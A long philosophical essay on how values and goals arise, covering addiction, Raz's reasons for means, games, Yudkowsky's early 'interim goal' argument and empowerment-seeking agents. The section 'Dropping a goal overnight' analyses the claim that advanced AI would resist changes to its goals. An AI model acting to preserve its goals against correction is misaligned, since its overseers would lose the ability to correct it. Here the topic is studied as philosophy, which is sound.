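*Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, applies the distinction to addiction. In the late stages, some addicts feel a powerful urge to take a drug that they don't expect to enjoy and don't enjoy when they take it. This seems to be more than habit, because an addict who can't inject a drug may snort it instead, and may plan carefully to get it. He is flexible about means, like the miser who moved his coins to the bank. The paper concludes that he has a goal, and that parts of the brain's reward system can create such a goal without the addict thinking it is good. Richard Holton and Berridge had made a similar argument in 2013.

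A hedonist might say that the addict takes the drug only as a means to relief from the urge. This may be true of many addicts, but the urge must exist before it can be relieved. If the paper is right, the addict who has this first urge pursues the drug for itself, without liking it or judging it good. Whether the drug is then a terminal value depends on whether valuing requires more than pursuit. The addict resembles Radioman, except that he may become very upset if he can't get the drug.

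People with anhedonia, a common symptom of depression, have lost interest or pleasure in things they used to enjoy. This definition covers both wanting and liking, and the evidence suggests that wanting is often more impaired. In a 2011 review, Michael Treadway and David Zald pointed out that depressed people generally rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do. Treadway and colleagues had already found that students with more symptoms of anhedonia were less willing to choose a harder task for more money.

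In *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, depressed patients squeezed a grip harder when they were emotionally aroused, but not when more money was at stake, even though they felt they had tried harder for the larger sums. The researchers suggested that this mismatch could make easy tasks feel much harder.

Someone may put in little effort because the reward matters less to him or because the effort seems harder. In *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017) found that people with damage to the basal ganglia and a nearby region were less sensitive to rewards than healthy people but normally sensitive to effort. The depressed patients may have a different problem, since they reported extra effort that grip measurements did not show. Addiction is a better example of people working hard for a reward that gives them no pleasure,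 since neither result shows this.

### What feelings contribute to value

In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav distinguishes several models of how feelings relate to the values that guide choice. The models imply different outcomes for someone who lost all feeling.

| Model | What feelings do | What should happen if they vanish |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | Reflect values that the brain has already worked out | Choices stay the same |
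| Source of learned value | Teach a person what an outcome is worth | Old preferences last, but new experiences no longer change them |
| Input to choice | Supply some of the information that goes into a decision | Choices get worse where that information matters |
| Separate driver | Push directly towards an action, sometimes against deliberate judgment | Impulses weaken and cool planning takes over |

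Patients with ventromedial damage only partly fit the last model. In imaginary dilemmas, they are more willing than other people to harm one person to save several, as one might expect if they decided by unemotional calculation. But they are also more likely to reject an unfair share of a sum of money, even though they then get nothing. Their difficulty correcting learned values fits the second model, but their inconsistency about foods and colours suggests that old preferences are impaired too.

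The by-product model is harder to rule out than EVR's case suggests. If the brain damage first disrupted his values, his feelings might have faded as a result, and he would have chosen badly even if those feelings had never influenced his choices. To refute the model, researchers would need to remove feelings without affecting anything else involved in valuing, and tumours do not cause such selective damage.

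Shenhav goes further than the four models and proposes that affect is the *only* kind of value that drives motivated behaviour. On his account, people imagine possible futures, feel something about each, and act to move towards the better feelings and away from the worse. A researcher, for example, finishes a grant application because she expects to feel good when she submits it or bad if she misses the deadline. Shenhav counts slight, brief and nearly neutral feelings as affect, so the theory also covers behaviour that doesn't seem emotional. It doesn't cover habits.

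EVR's indecision fits this hypothesis if all his options had come to feel much the same. Schmidt's patients suggest that feeling may not be enough to produce action, at least if their skin responses reflected the kind of affect Shenhav has in mind. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* proposes that motivation is a separate function between emotion and action, which would explain how those patients could respond to money without working for it. Shenhav could accept that feelings need other working mechanisms to produce action. His claim that only feeling can supply the value is harder to test, because no patient has lost all feeling, and a broad definition of affect makes it hard to tell when someone has.

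The psychologist Agnes Moors rejects a sharp division between emotional and unemotional action for a different reason. She argues that both depend mainly on goal-directed processes, so there is no firm difference in mechanism between them. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie commented on this argument in *Kinds of Goal-Directed Processes and Kinds of Values* (*Emotion Review*, 2026). The grip experiment gives some reason to think that goal-directed processes come in different kinds. Both of its tasks involved pursuing a goal, but the patients performed normally when a researcher told them how hard to squeeze, whereas when they squeezed to win money, the size of the prize made no difference.

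## The ticket buyer and the game player: working toward an outcome one does not care about

The patients in the grip experiment squeezed when told to, though they had no obvious interest in the result. Healthy people also work towards outcomes they don't care about, sometimes for pay and sometimes for fun.

Suppose a woman could buy a ticket to a superb concert that Claudio Abbado is conducting in her city tonight, but she has no wish to hear an orchestra. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2005) defended a principle on which she still has a reason to buy the ticket. He assumed that when something is good in itself, its value gives everyone a reason to engage with it, unless doing so is deeply impossible. Anyone therefore has a reason to hear Abbado, though nobody today has a reason to attend the party in Plato's *Symposium*. Other reasons often outweigh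 such a reason or are just as good, so the woman does nothing wrong if she stays at home with a novel.

Raz then argued for a "facilitative principle", according to which anyone with an undefeated reason to do something has reason to carry out one, but only one, of the plans that would enable her to do it. The principle applies whatever her ends are. If nothing better competes with the concert, she has a reason to buy a ticket even though she doesn't want to go.

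Raz's most persuasive example is Annabel, who cares only about her career and feeds her two-year-old only when the crying disturbs her or she fears prosecution. It would be absurd to say that Annabel has a reason to feed the child but no reason to buy food. But feeding a child is a duty, unlike hearing Abbado. For optional goods, Raz offers Betty, who moves to a big city for its cultural life although she regularly follows only modern dance. Her choice makes sense to other people, and he takes this to show that she has a reason for it. This is weaker evidence, because Betty may want to keep her options open in case her tastes change, like the student saving for his fifties.

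Raz also thinks that nobody has a reason to take a step towards something she certainly won't do. The woman has a reason to buy a ticket if she would then go to the concert, but not if she certainly wouldn't. Her indifference can therefore matter, because it affects what she will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses a similar case, Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book but probably won't write the review if he accepts the commission. If hearing the concert is worth 10, the ticket is worth 9 for a music lover who would use it nine times in ten, and 1 for a woman who would use it one time in ten.

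Having a reason to buy the ticket doesn't mean that she values buying it. She may know that the concert is worth hearing and have no desire to go. If she buys a ticket because she knows this, hearing good music has become one of her ends, as making a vaccine was for the Vulcan biologist. If she buys it to please her sister, her end is her sister's pleasure. Hume thought that people who were indifferent to an end would be equally indifferent to the means. He may be right about what people value, but if Raz is right, they can still have a reason to take the means.

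### Poison and blades of grass

Raz holds that adopting the goal of killing an innocent person gives a man no reason to buy poison, not even a weak one. He concludes that having an end doesn't provide a reason to pursue it. People who pursue worthless ends still act intelligibly, because they believe the ends are worth having, but that belief may be false.

Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, replies that this is less obvious than it looks. He defends the rule that if someone has an end, she has a reason to do whatever is necessary to achieve it. The rule implies that someone who aims to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn has a reason to seek security clearance. Most people would say she has none. Schroeder thinks they would say the same if she had only a very weak reason, because we mention reasons to help people decide what to do and so usually mention only those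 that deserve some weight.

He gives the example that you have a reason to eat your car. This sounds false, but it sounds slightly less absurd when he explains that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and less absurd still when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get and that you shouldn't even consider it. The grass-counter's reason might be equally poor.

Schroeder also compares reasons for action with evidence. In his example, you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off. Then you learn that Tom has an identical twin. What you saw is now weaker evidence that Tom is a thief, but it is still evidence, since it would become weaker again if there were a third identical brother. If each brother were equally likely to be the thief, the probability that it was Tom would be 1/2 with two brothers, 1/3 with three and 1/100 with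 a hundred, but never 0. Schroeder suggests that the wickedness of an end might likewise shrink the reason for the means almost to nothing without removing it.

Raz needed a similar defence for his own principle. The philosopher John Broome objected that if you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, the principle gives you a reason to kill yourself, since that would work as well as eating lunch. Raz answered in *Instrumental Rationality* (2005) that perhaps you do have such a reason, and cited Schroeder's point that very weak reasons sound like no reason at all. But if that reason can exist and be too weak to mention, the grass-counter's reason might be too. Raz therefore can't rely only on how odd it sounds to say that she has one. Schroeder has shown that people could be mistaken in denying that she has a reason, but he hasn't shown that she has one.

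Raz does allow that adopting a *worthwhile* goal changes a person's reasons. Buying a rare stamp may be pointless for most people, but a collector has a reason to do it. Running a marathon on 20 August matters much more to someone who has set out to run one every day that month than to someone who is curious what it feels like. On Raz's account, everyone has conditional reasons, such as a reason to buy certain stamps *if* one collects stamps, and taking up the goal fulfils the condition. The goal must be both worth pursuing and the person's own. By this standard, the grass-counter has adopted a goal that is not worth pursuing, and the woman who ignores Abbado has not made a worthwhile goal her own.

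### Carrying someone else's piano

The removal man doesn't care whether anybody plays the piano he carries upstairs, but his client does. Suppose she would pay up to £300 to have it in her flat, he would carry it for anything over £80, and they agree on £150. She wants the piano upstairs so that she can play it, which she enjoys for its own sake. He wants the money to pay for his daughter's school trip, because he wants her to be happy.

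The dependence test shows which of these ends he is working for. If the client tells him on the second landing that she no longer likes music but will still pay him to finish the job, he keeps climbing, whereas if she tells him she has no money, he puts the piano down. His work therefore depends on his own terminal value, his daughter's happiness. The client's love of music explains why there is a job for him to do, and why he carries the piano to her flat and not to the one below, but it matters to him only because it leads her to pay.

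If she had paid in advance and could not get the money back, he might still finish the job to protect his reputation, in which case he would be working for future wages. He might also finish it because he said he would. Raz holds that a promise gives a person a reason to keep it. If the man keeps his word whatever the consequences, he values keeping it terminally, and he can do so without any interest in pianos.

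A worker may have a good reason to pursue an end that his employer has no reason to pursue. Suppose the grass-counter hires a student to do the counting for £100, which he needs for his rent. If Raz is right, the grass-counter has no reason to want the number, but the student has a reason to find it. Raz's principle has the uncomfortable consequence that, if a man needs money for something worthwhile, even a horrible way of getting it seems to have something in its favour. Raz mentions killing an aunt to get the fare for a bus ride home. He would say that the reasons against killing her are overwhelming, but he would not deny that the fare is a reason for it.

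Someone who works for another person's ends still needs a terminal value of his own. A butler might be so devoted that he wanted only what his employer wanted. He would polish the silver while she liked it polished and stop as soon as she changed her mind, but he would want her to get her way for its own sake. If he didn't care about that, or about his wages, his comfort or anything else, he would have no motive to follow her orders.

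### How reasons pass from ends to means

The merits of an end presumably give some support to the means, but the exact rule is hard to state. On one simple version, if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever would be sufficient for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of someone who ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying there would be sufficient, but it isn't true that they ought to fly, because the flight costs more than the job pays and a merchant ship offers free passage.

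A weaker rule is that a reason for the end is always *some* reason for a sufficient means. This goes wrong when people apply it one step at a time. Kenny needs both a cake and bread for a display about Marie Antoinette, so he has reason to bake a loaf. Baking a giant loaf is a sufficient means to that, so by the rule he has some reason to bake one, even though it would use up the flour he needs for the cake. The steam shovel that got the chocolate lover into his car by ripping off the door failed in the same way.

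A means can also be sufficient but superfluous. A doctor will certainly give a patient a drug that relieves his pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. The second drug would help to cause the relief, but the doctor has no reason to give it, because the first drug alone would relieve the pain just as well.

A planner that compares whole courses of action avoids these mistakes. It subtracts the cost of the flight, accounts for the missing cake, and gives the second drug a value of 0 because the result is the same either way. But we can't tell from the arithmetic where the value of the end came from. If the 10 at the end of a calculation measures how good a concert is, the figure for the ticket measures how strong a reason there is to buy it. But the 10 could instead measure how much somebody wants a murder,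 and then the figure for the poison measures only how well it would serve his purpose.

*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) sets out a dilemma about where reasons for means come from. Suppose a woman chooses the first of two films that are equally worth seeing. If her reasons come only from the merits of the films, she still has as much reason to buy a ticket for the second, and her choice seems to make no difference. If her reasons come from her choice, a murderer can give himself a reason to buy poison by deciding to kill. The article proposes that an instrumental reason is a reason to do something *for the sake of* an end, not merely a reason to do it. This would at least distinguish someone who buys a concert ticket to hear the music from someone who buys the same ticket to please her sister.

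### The woman who won't make an offer

Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but she says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. Philosophers call this instrumental incoherence. A person is incoherent in this way if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

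The word "now" matters because someone can have a goal without yet intending to take the means. A student can intend to earn a doctorate without yet intending to hand in the final paperwork. Raz adds the case of a smoker who intends to quit and knows that the only way is to stop at once, but is still working up the courage, and Raz doesn't think he is irrational yet.

Being coherent is different from doing what one has reason to do. If Annabel leaves the cupboard bare, she ignores a strong reason, but she is coherent because feeding the child isn't one of her ends. A would-be murderer who knows that he needs poison but refuses to buy it is incoherent, although Raz thinks he has no reason to buy it. He can become coherent either by buying the poison or by giving up the murder. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* therefore argues for a requirement to either intend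 the means or not intend the end. The requirement is "wide-scope" because it applies to the combination of end and means, not to the means alone.

Raz doubted that this keeps the murderer from having a reason to buy poison. If you have a reason to buy milk and the shop stocks two brands, you have a reason to buy either one. Likewise, if the murderer has a reason either to buy the poison or to drop his plan, he seems to have a reason to buy the poison. Raz therefore treats incoherence as a failure to function properly as an agent, and denies that there is always a reason to correct it. Schroeder replies that if there is any reason at all to function properly, the murderer again has a reason to buy the poison.

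Schroeder also thinks the two ways of becoming coherent differ. Someone who has promised to help you move house can turn up with a van, or he can persuade you to release him. He doesn't break his promise either way, but in the first case he keeps it and in the second he only escapes it. Similarly, the woman satisfies the wide-scope requirement whether she meets the pressure to make an offer by making one or escapes it by deciding that she doesn't want a car.

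### Dropping a goal overnight

If dropping an end is enough for coherence, a rational agent might be free to drop any end it has. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, use this point against the common claim that almost any advanced AI would protect its goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve a goal that it keeps. They separate rationality about means from rationality about ends, which concerns whether reasons support one's goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one.

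An online discussion, also called *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, includes the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She has failed by the standard of her old goal, but not by that of any goal she holds on Tuesday. Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it usually helps an agent achieve the goal. He claims only that giving up a goal is not irrational.

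Several readers objected that Ronya should judge Tuesday by the goal she has on Monday. One of them imagined an agent that wants paperclips and has two possible actions. Both produce ten paperclips today, but the second also changes its goal to making cakes. If the agent would make ten paperclips a day for ten days with its goal unchanged, then by its present goal the first action is worth 100 paperclips and the second 10. An agent that considered only today would value the two actions equally.

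Another reader compared two ways of adding up the future, where V₀ is the value an outcome has by today's goal and V₁ its value by tomorrow's:

judged by today's goal: V₀(today) + V₀(tomorrow) + …

judged by the goal of the day: V₀(today) + V₁(tomorrow) + …

An agent that used the second sum would want to switch at once to very easy goals, which seems a strange way to care about anything. Southan answered that the paper doesn't assume any particular utility function or predict that agents will change their goals. He wrote that abandoning a goal need not satisfy an agent but doesn't leave it dissatisfied.

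The sharpest objection concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. Southan and colleagues hold that while she still has the goal, she can't fail at it by losing it. The critic replied that irrationality about means consists in not taking a step one knows to be necessary, rather than in failing to reach the end. If Marian doesn't press the button, she makes that mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue.

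The critic seems right about Marian. As long as she intends to paint the wall and believes she must press the button now, but won't press it, she is incoherent in the same way as the woman who won't make an offer for the car. The paper's argument works better for an agent that gives up its goal at the moment it decides not to protect it, and so is never incoherent. Ronya may be such an agent. But her wish for cake can't have led her to that decision, because judged by that wish, it was the worse option. She must have had another aim or acted on a whim. So coherence allows her to drop the goal, but reasoning from the goal would not lead her to drop it.

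An agent may also be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Andreou (2023) discusses this view, which is Sergio Tenenbaum's. A man who wants to write a book may have a decent excuse each day for not writing, and still have no book after ten years. Raz makes a related point about people who change course every other day. He sees nothing wrong with any one change, but thinks the tendency makes them less effective agents.

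One reader of the paper suspected that it depends on an odd idea of a goal, since someone who doesn't care whether she achieves her goal hardly has one. But games suggest that people can energetically pursue a goal for an evening without caring whether they achieve it.

### Trying to win

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If a golfer only wanted the ball in the hole, she could carry it there and drop it in. Instead, she accepts rules that forbid the efficient methods, because those rules make golf possible. A removal man would be delighted to get a piano upstairs by pressing a button, but a golfer who used a button to get the ball in the hole would not be playing golf.

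A golfer might still care about having won. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), distinguishes "achievement play", playing for the sake of winning, from "striving play", trying to win for the sake of the struggle. He points to party games such as Twister, where the best part is falling over. A fall is funny only if the players are really trying to stay up, so they must aim at an outcome they would be sorry to achieve every time. He also describes a player who refuses to study a strategy guide because he would then beat his wife too easily and spoil the game for both of them.

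The two kinds of player may make the same moves, but they should choose different opponents. Suppose one player assigns a value of 10 to having won and no value to anything else, while the other values only the struggle.

| Opponent | Chance of winning | Worth to the player who wants to have won | Worth to the player who wants the struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner | 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| An equal | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
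| A champion | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

The first player picks the beginner as an opponent, and the second picks the equal. In practice, the choice is weaker evidence of why someone plays, because some people who play for achievement take pride only in difficult victories.

The dependence test can mislead if it removes the outcome during the game. A striving player who learns halfway through a chess game that she can no longer win or draw may lose interest, even though she is not playing for the result, because she needs a result to struggle towards. It is better to change the outcome after the game. If a spilt drink ruins the score sheet and nobody can remember who won, the achievement player has lost what he came for, but the striving player has already had the struggle she wanted.

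People usually do something because they want its outcome. A striving player instead adopts an outcome as her goal because she wants the activity of pursuing it. Nguyen calls this a motivational inversion. During the game, checkmate is her goal and guides her moves, just as a piano's arrival guides the removal man's work. But her wish for checkmate is itself a means to an absorbing struggle, which she values for its own sake. Her case is compatible with the regress argument, since her chain of means and ends stops at the playing.

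The game player has to care about winning while she plays. If she kept reminding herself that the result didn't matter, she would play carelessly and miss out on the struggle as well. Many players feel real dismay when they lose a rook and forget about it soon after the game. Because she is indifferent only to having won, she is an imperfect example of someone who pursues an outcome without caring about it. A professional who has grown sick of chess and plays only for the prize money is more like the removal man.

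Striving play also gives a natural example of a goal that someone may abandon without being irrational. When the game ends, the player stops wanting to trap her opponent's king. She had planned to drop that goal once it had served its purpose, whereas Marian had no such plan for her wall.

### Something to do

Harry Frankfurt applied a similar thought to whole lives in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). We usually think of final ends as giving value to the means. Frankfurt pointed out that final ends are also useful, because without them we would have nothing worthwhile to do and would be bored. He considered this boredom a serious threat to the liveliness of the mind. People therefore need goals partly for the activity that goals make possible. When choosing between two ends, it makes sense to ask what it would be like to spend years pursuing each, as well as how good it would be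 to achieve it.

This looks like the case of the man who keeps his car for his job and his job for his car. The work is worth doing because it serves the end, which is worth having because it provides the work. If neither had any other value, both would be worthless. Frankfurt avoids this problem because he thinks people value useful work for itself as well as for its results. The work has to be useful, since few people would want to spend their lives digging holes and filling them in again. But it can't be useful unless they also care about what it produces.

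David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends* (1994), explained how someone can choose a final end for a reason without turning it into a mere means. He described "maieutic" ends, from the Greek word for midwifery, which people achieve by coming to have other ends. A young woman may want a career to devote herself to before she knows which one. After considering medicine and law, she chooses medicine. *Adopting* the goal of healing people serves her wish for a career, but she then *pursues* that goal so that her patients will get better, not for the sake of having a career.

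Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, cites Schmidtz in replying to Raz. Raz argued that people who dither over which ends to adopt make the same kind of mistake as people who dither over means, so irrationality about means is not distinctive. Sobel answered that someone who fails to adopt ends may be failing to take the means to an end she already has, such as not wasting her time. An example would be a person who wants a career but spends her twenties unable to choose between medicine and law.

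Schmidtz's doctor and Nguyen's player both take up a goal for the sake of something else, but only the doctor comes to care about the outcome for itself. A doctor who wanted only absorbing work would regret a cure that left her without patients, as a golfer would regret a ball that always rolled into the hole. One who had come to value healing people for itself would be glad of the cure and look for something else to do.

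## A mind that starts with no goals

Schmidtz's young woman wanted a career before she knew which one, so she already had an aim, which led her to look for others. Suppose a mind lacks even that aim. It can predict what each of its actions would lead to, but it doesn't prefer any outcome to any other. Could it reason its way to a goal?

A utility function for such a mind gives every outcome the same number, c. The probabilities of an action's possible outcomes add up to 1, so

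EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × c = c × Σ P(outcome | action) = c

Every action scores c, whatever the mind believes and however clever it is. The difference in score between taking a step and not taking it is therefore c − c = 0, so no step has instrumental value. This includes anything the mind might do to prepare for later, such as thinking harder, storing fuel or staying switched on.

Sitting still also scores c, so the proof doesn't imply that the mind would do nothing. If it acts, something other than a preference must determine what it does. Suppose its options come in a list and it always takes the top one. If "pick up a coin" is at the top every day, the mind will pile up coins as a miser would. But if someone shuffles the list, the hoarding will stop, whereas a miser would choose the coin wherever it appeared.

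### The interim goal

As a teenager, Yudkowsky thought he had found a way for a mind with no goals to acquire one. In *Re: Vegetarianism and Ethics* (1996), a post to the Extropians mailing list, he asked whether a perfect reasoner that gave no goal any value in advance would ever correctly arrive at a goal with positive value. He answered that it would at least arrive at the goal of finding out what the ultimate goal is, which he called an interim goal. If some goal has positive value, he argued, then learning which one it is must be a step towards it.

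The mind may think it very likely that nothing has any value. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions*, argued that this makes no difference to its choices. If every goal has a value of zero, all choices are equally good, so that possibility doesn't affect how they compare. The mind can therefore act as if something matters without believing that it does.

Suppose the mind assigns a probability of 0.98 to nothing mattering, 0.01 to X being worth 1 and Y being worth 0, and 0.01 to the reverse. It can do X now, do Y now, or find out the truth and then act on it.

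| What is true | Probability | Do X now | Do Y now | Find out, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X is worth 1, Y nothing | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y is worth 1, X nothing | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Finding out first is worth twice as much as acting at once. The gain from knowing before acting, which decision theorists call the value of information, is 0.01 here. Finding out first would still be better if the mind were certain that something mattered and gave X and Y a probability of 0.5 each. In that case it would be worth 1, compared with 0.5 for acting at once.

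The argument greatly affected what Yudkowsky thought humanity should do. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he held that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors. People had argued about the meaning of life for thousands of years without settling it, so he thought they should build a mind much smarter than their own and let it find the answer.

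### Head and heart

Other members of the list doubted that anyone needed the universe to supply a goal. Clark (1997), in *The Meaning of Life*, wrote that he would assign his own values, whatever values the universe might have. Yudkowsky (1997), in *The Religion of Arbitrary Value*, replied that values chosen this way are circular beliefs, which people hold because they already hold them and would have no reason to readopt if they stopped. He also thought that evolution had chosen these values. If people's genes gave survival a value of +42, they would call survival the meaning of life, and if the genes gave it −42, they would say the same of death. Yudkowsky refused to give "one arbitrary number such power over my life".

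Yudkowsky also did not think that pursuing something makes it valuable. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, and he asked why a thing should become valuable when a human works to maximise it, but not when a simple machine does. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good, but Clark could answer that he was talking about what mattered to him.

To show how goals could rest on reasons, Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Meaning of Life*, sketched a small computer program. Each goal in it has a value, which is a number, and a justification, which is a list of the further goals it serves. Dressing properly serves two. It helps with reproduction, which is worth 400, and it helps to prevent embarrassment, which is worth −300. The program multiplies each figure by a weight for how far dressing properly affects it, then adds the results:

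dressing properly = 0.32 × 400 + (−0.74) × (−300) = 128 + 222 = 350

He wrote that the two parts of a goal can diverge in people. Something may be highly justified and still have a negative value for no good reason. When that happened, he tried to follow the justification. He told Clark that he identified with the head and Clark with the heart.

But the program's justification lists for reproduction and embarrassment are empty. The programmer typed in their values, and if he had typed 0 for both, dressing properly would be worth 0 too. *Re: The Meaning of Life* (1997), a reply sent the next day, objected that justification has to start from premises, which logic cannot supply. In human beings, the premises come "from the heart", and the head works out how to get what the heart wants. On this view, reasoning carefully about goals is sensible, but it doesn't produce the most basic ones.

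The reply is right about the program, but a judgment might supply what the program lacks without any feeling, as Chalmers thinks it does in a Vulcan. Jones (1997), in *The Meaning of Life*, thought that a goal from outside could still give a person's life meaning if the person freely chose to be moved by it. A mind with no goals would have trouble making that choice, because it would have no preference to base it on.

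### What the calculation takes for granted

Yudkowsky meant the interim goal to be the one goal that nobody had to type in. The arithmetic in its favour is correct, but each 1 in the table can mean two things. It may mean that X is worth doing, as a fact about the world. In *Re: stability of goals*, Yudkowsky took this view of morality, and thought that any rational system would discover the true goals just as it would discover the speed of light. The 1 may instead mean that the mind *wants* to do X if X is worth doing. The calculation can guide the mind only if the numbers measure what it wants.

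A mind with no preferences could believe that X may be worth doing and still assign doing X a utility of 0, even supposing that it is worth doing. Every outcome would then have a utility of 0, and the expected value of finding out whether X is worth doing would also be 0. A mind that searches for the ultimate goal must therefore start with the terminal value of doing whatever is worth doing. This goal is unusual because the mind doesn't yet know what achieving it would involve. But it still ranks outcomes, since the mind would rather do X than Y in a world where only X is worth doing.

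If Raz is right that good things give everyone a reason to pursue them, the goalless mind may have a reason to do X, and perhaps a reason to find out about X. It could know this, but the knowledge would not lead it to act unless it was also disposed to act on its reasons, and that disposition would function as a goal.

By March 1999 the argument no longer relied on objective morality. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, wrote that the mind assumes one option in any choice is "most correct", and that this is enough for it to choose. But this works only if the mind's builders have made it take whichever option it believes to be most correct. Similarly, a program that searches for worthwhile goals needs a test for when it has found one, and whoever writes that test gives the program its values, or at least a rule for recognising them.

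The table also puts the worth of X and the worth of Y on one scale. If the mind loses nothing by searching and is certain to find the answer, the scale doesn't matter, because the mind will do whichever is worthwhile. Suppose instead that the search takes so long that the mind has only a 0.6 chance of still being able to act afterwards. Searching is then worth 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.012, which is still more than the 0.01 from acting at once. But if Y would be worth 10 instead of 1 if it turned out to be worthwhile, doing Y at once is worth 0.10 and searching only 0.066. Whether the mind should search first now depends on how much Y would matter in one possible world compared with X in another, and the mind would have to make that comparison before it had found out what matters.

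### What if the search is the worst thing to do?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was then at the London School of Economics and on the same mailing list, raised two objections to the interim goal in *Re: FAQ Additions* (Bostrom, 1999). One was that a mind that knows nothing about objective values has no grounds for thinking it safe to look for them, because for all it knows, the search has horribly negative utility.

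We can add this to the table by moving 0.01 of probability from the hypothesis that nothing matters to the hypothesis that searching is itself worth −5. Finding out is then worth 0.02 − 0.05, or −0.03, so the mind should not search. A hypothesis that searching is worth +5 could offset this, but a mind that knew nothing about value would have no basis for judging how likely either hypothesis was. So the interim goal depends on some prior opinion about what is probably worth doing.

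In the standard mathematical models, information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that these models assume knowledge has no value for its own sake. A mind that doesn't know what is valuable can't rule out that knowing, or not knowing, is valuable in itself.

The other objection was that rational agents maximise expected utility according to their *present* preferences. If someone doesn't care about objective values and would rather play the computer game Duke Nukem, he is not irrational to play it, provided he has thought about the long-term consequences. Bostrom allowed that this might not be noble. Raz would reject this theory of rationality, but the objection correctly describes how expected utility works, and the interim goal argument was supposed to be a calculation of expected utility.

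### Preferences that survive if nothing matters

The argument's author changed his mind gradually, beginning with a small doubt in 2000 that he describes in a later essay, *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that people might want an artificial mind not to kill them *even if life is meaningless*. Brian Atkins, for example, who was funding his research institute, would presumably prefer to stay alive either way.

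This doubt is more serious than it first seemed. The possibility that nothing matters drops out of the calculation only if every entry in its row is the same. Suppose a woman who thinks that nothing matters objectively still wants to live, and assigns −0.1 to the danger that the search poses to her life. For her, searching is worth 0.02 − 0.98 × 0.1, or −0.078, because the row that was supposed to cancel out makes the total negative. This gives her a good reason, from her point of view, to oppose the search, whether or not anyone can show that her life has objective value.

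In *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, Yudkowsky (2000) still maintained that a mind needs no initial goals, but now thought its builders could give it default goals in case life turned out to have no meaning. He later abandoned the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had been treating utility as a substance that things contain, so "life is meaningless" meant that everything contained none of it. But if every outcome had a utility of 100, that possibility would cancel out just as well, because an agent would still have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

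He had also assumed that an argument that could compel any mind to act would have to be an argument for doing what is right. But if some argument did compel every mind, it might compel them to do something dreadful, and a mind might understand exactly what people mean by "right" and have no inclination to do it.

### Keeping options open

The interim goal told a mind to look for something worth doing. Researchers in robotics have tried giving agents something to do that seems to serve no goal in particular. In *Empowerment* (2005), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. They treated the agent's surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with actions going in at one end and sensor readings coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, in bits:

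empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor readings)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the agent's actions from the later readings. The maximum is the highest value the agent could achieve by varying how often it uses each available action sequence. If every sequence has a definite result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can bring about.

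Suppose an agent lives on a grid of square cells. At each step it can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west, and it looks two steps ahead.

| Where the agent is | Cells it can be in after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The middle of a large open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| A corner of the same floor | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| The end of a narrow corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| A locked cupboard one cell wide | 1 | 0 bits |

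An agent that seeks empowerment will leave the corner and stay out of the cupboard. Empowerment counts only futures that the agent can *bring about*. If the floor were so slippery that every move left the agent in one of the 13 cells at random, all 13 would still be possible, but its empowerment would be 0. It would also be 0 if the agent's sensors couldn't distinguish one cell from another.

The idea can produce surprisingly purposeful behaviour. In 2011 Tobias Jung, Polani and Peter Stone showed that an agent seeking empowerment would swing a simulated pendulum up and balance it, though it had not been given that goal. A balanced pendulum can quickly fall either way, so small pushes give the agent a wide choice of futures. Franziska Brändle and colleagues reported in 2023 that empowerment also helped explain how people explored an online game in which they combined elements to make new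 ones. Players seemed to favour elements they expected to lead to many further combinations.

Other researchers have built assistants that try to increase somebody else's empowerment. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues described how an assistant can help a person without first working out what the person wants, by giving the person's own actions more influence over what happens. Later work applied the idea to a programming assistant that fills in the predictable parts of a program and leaves the real choices to the person. In these cases the options are useful because the person has goals to pursue with them.

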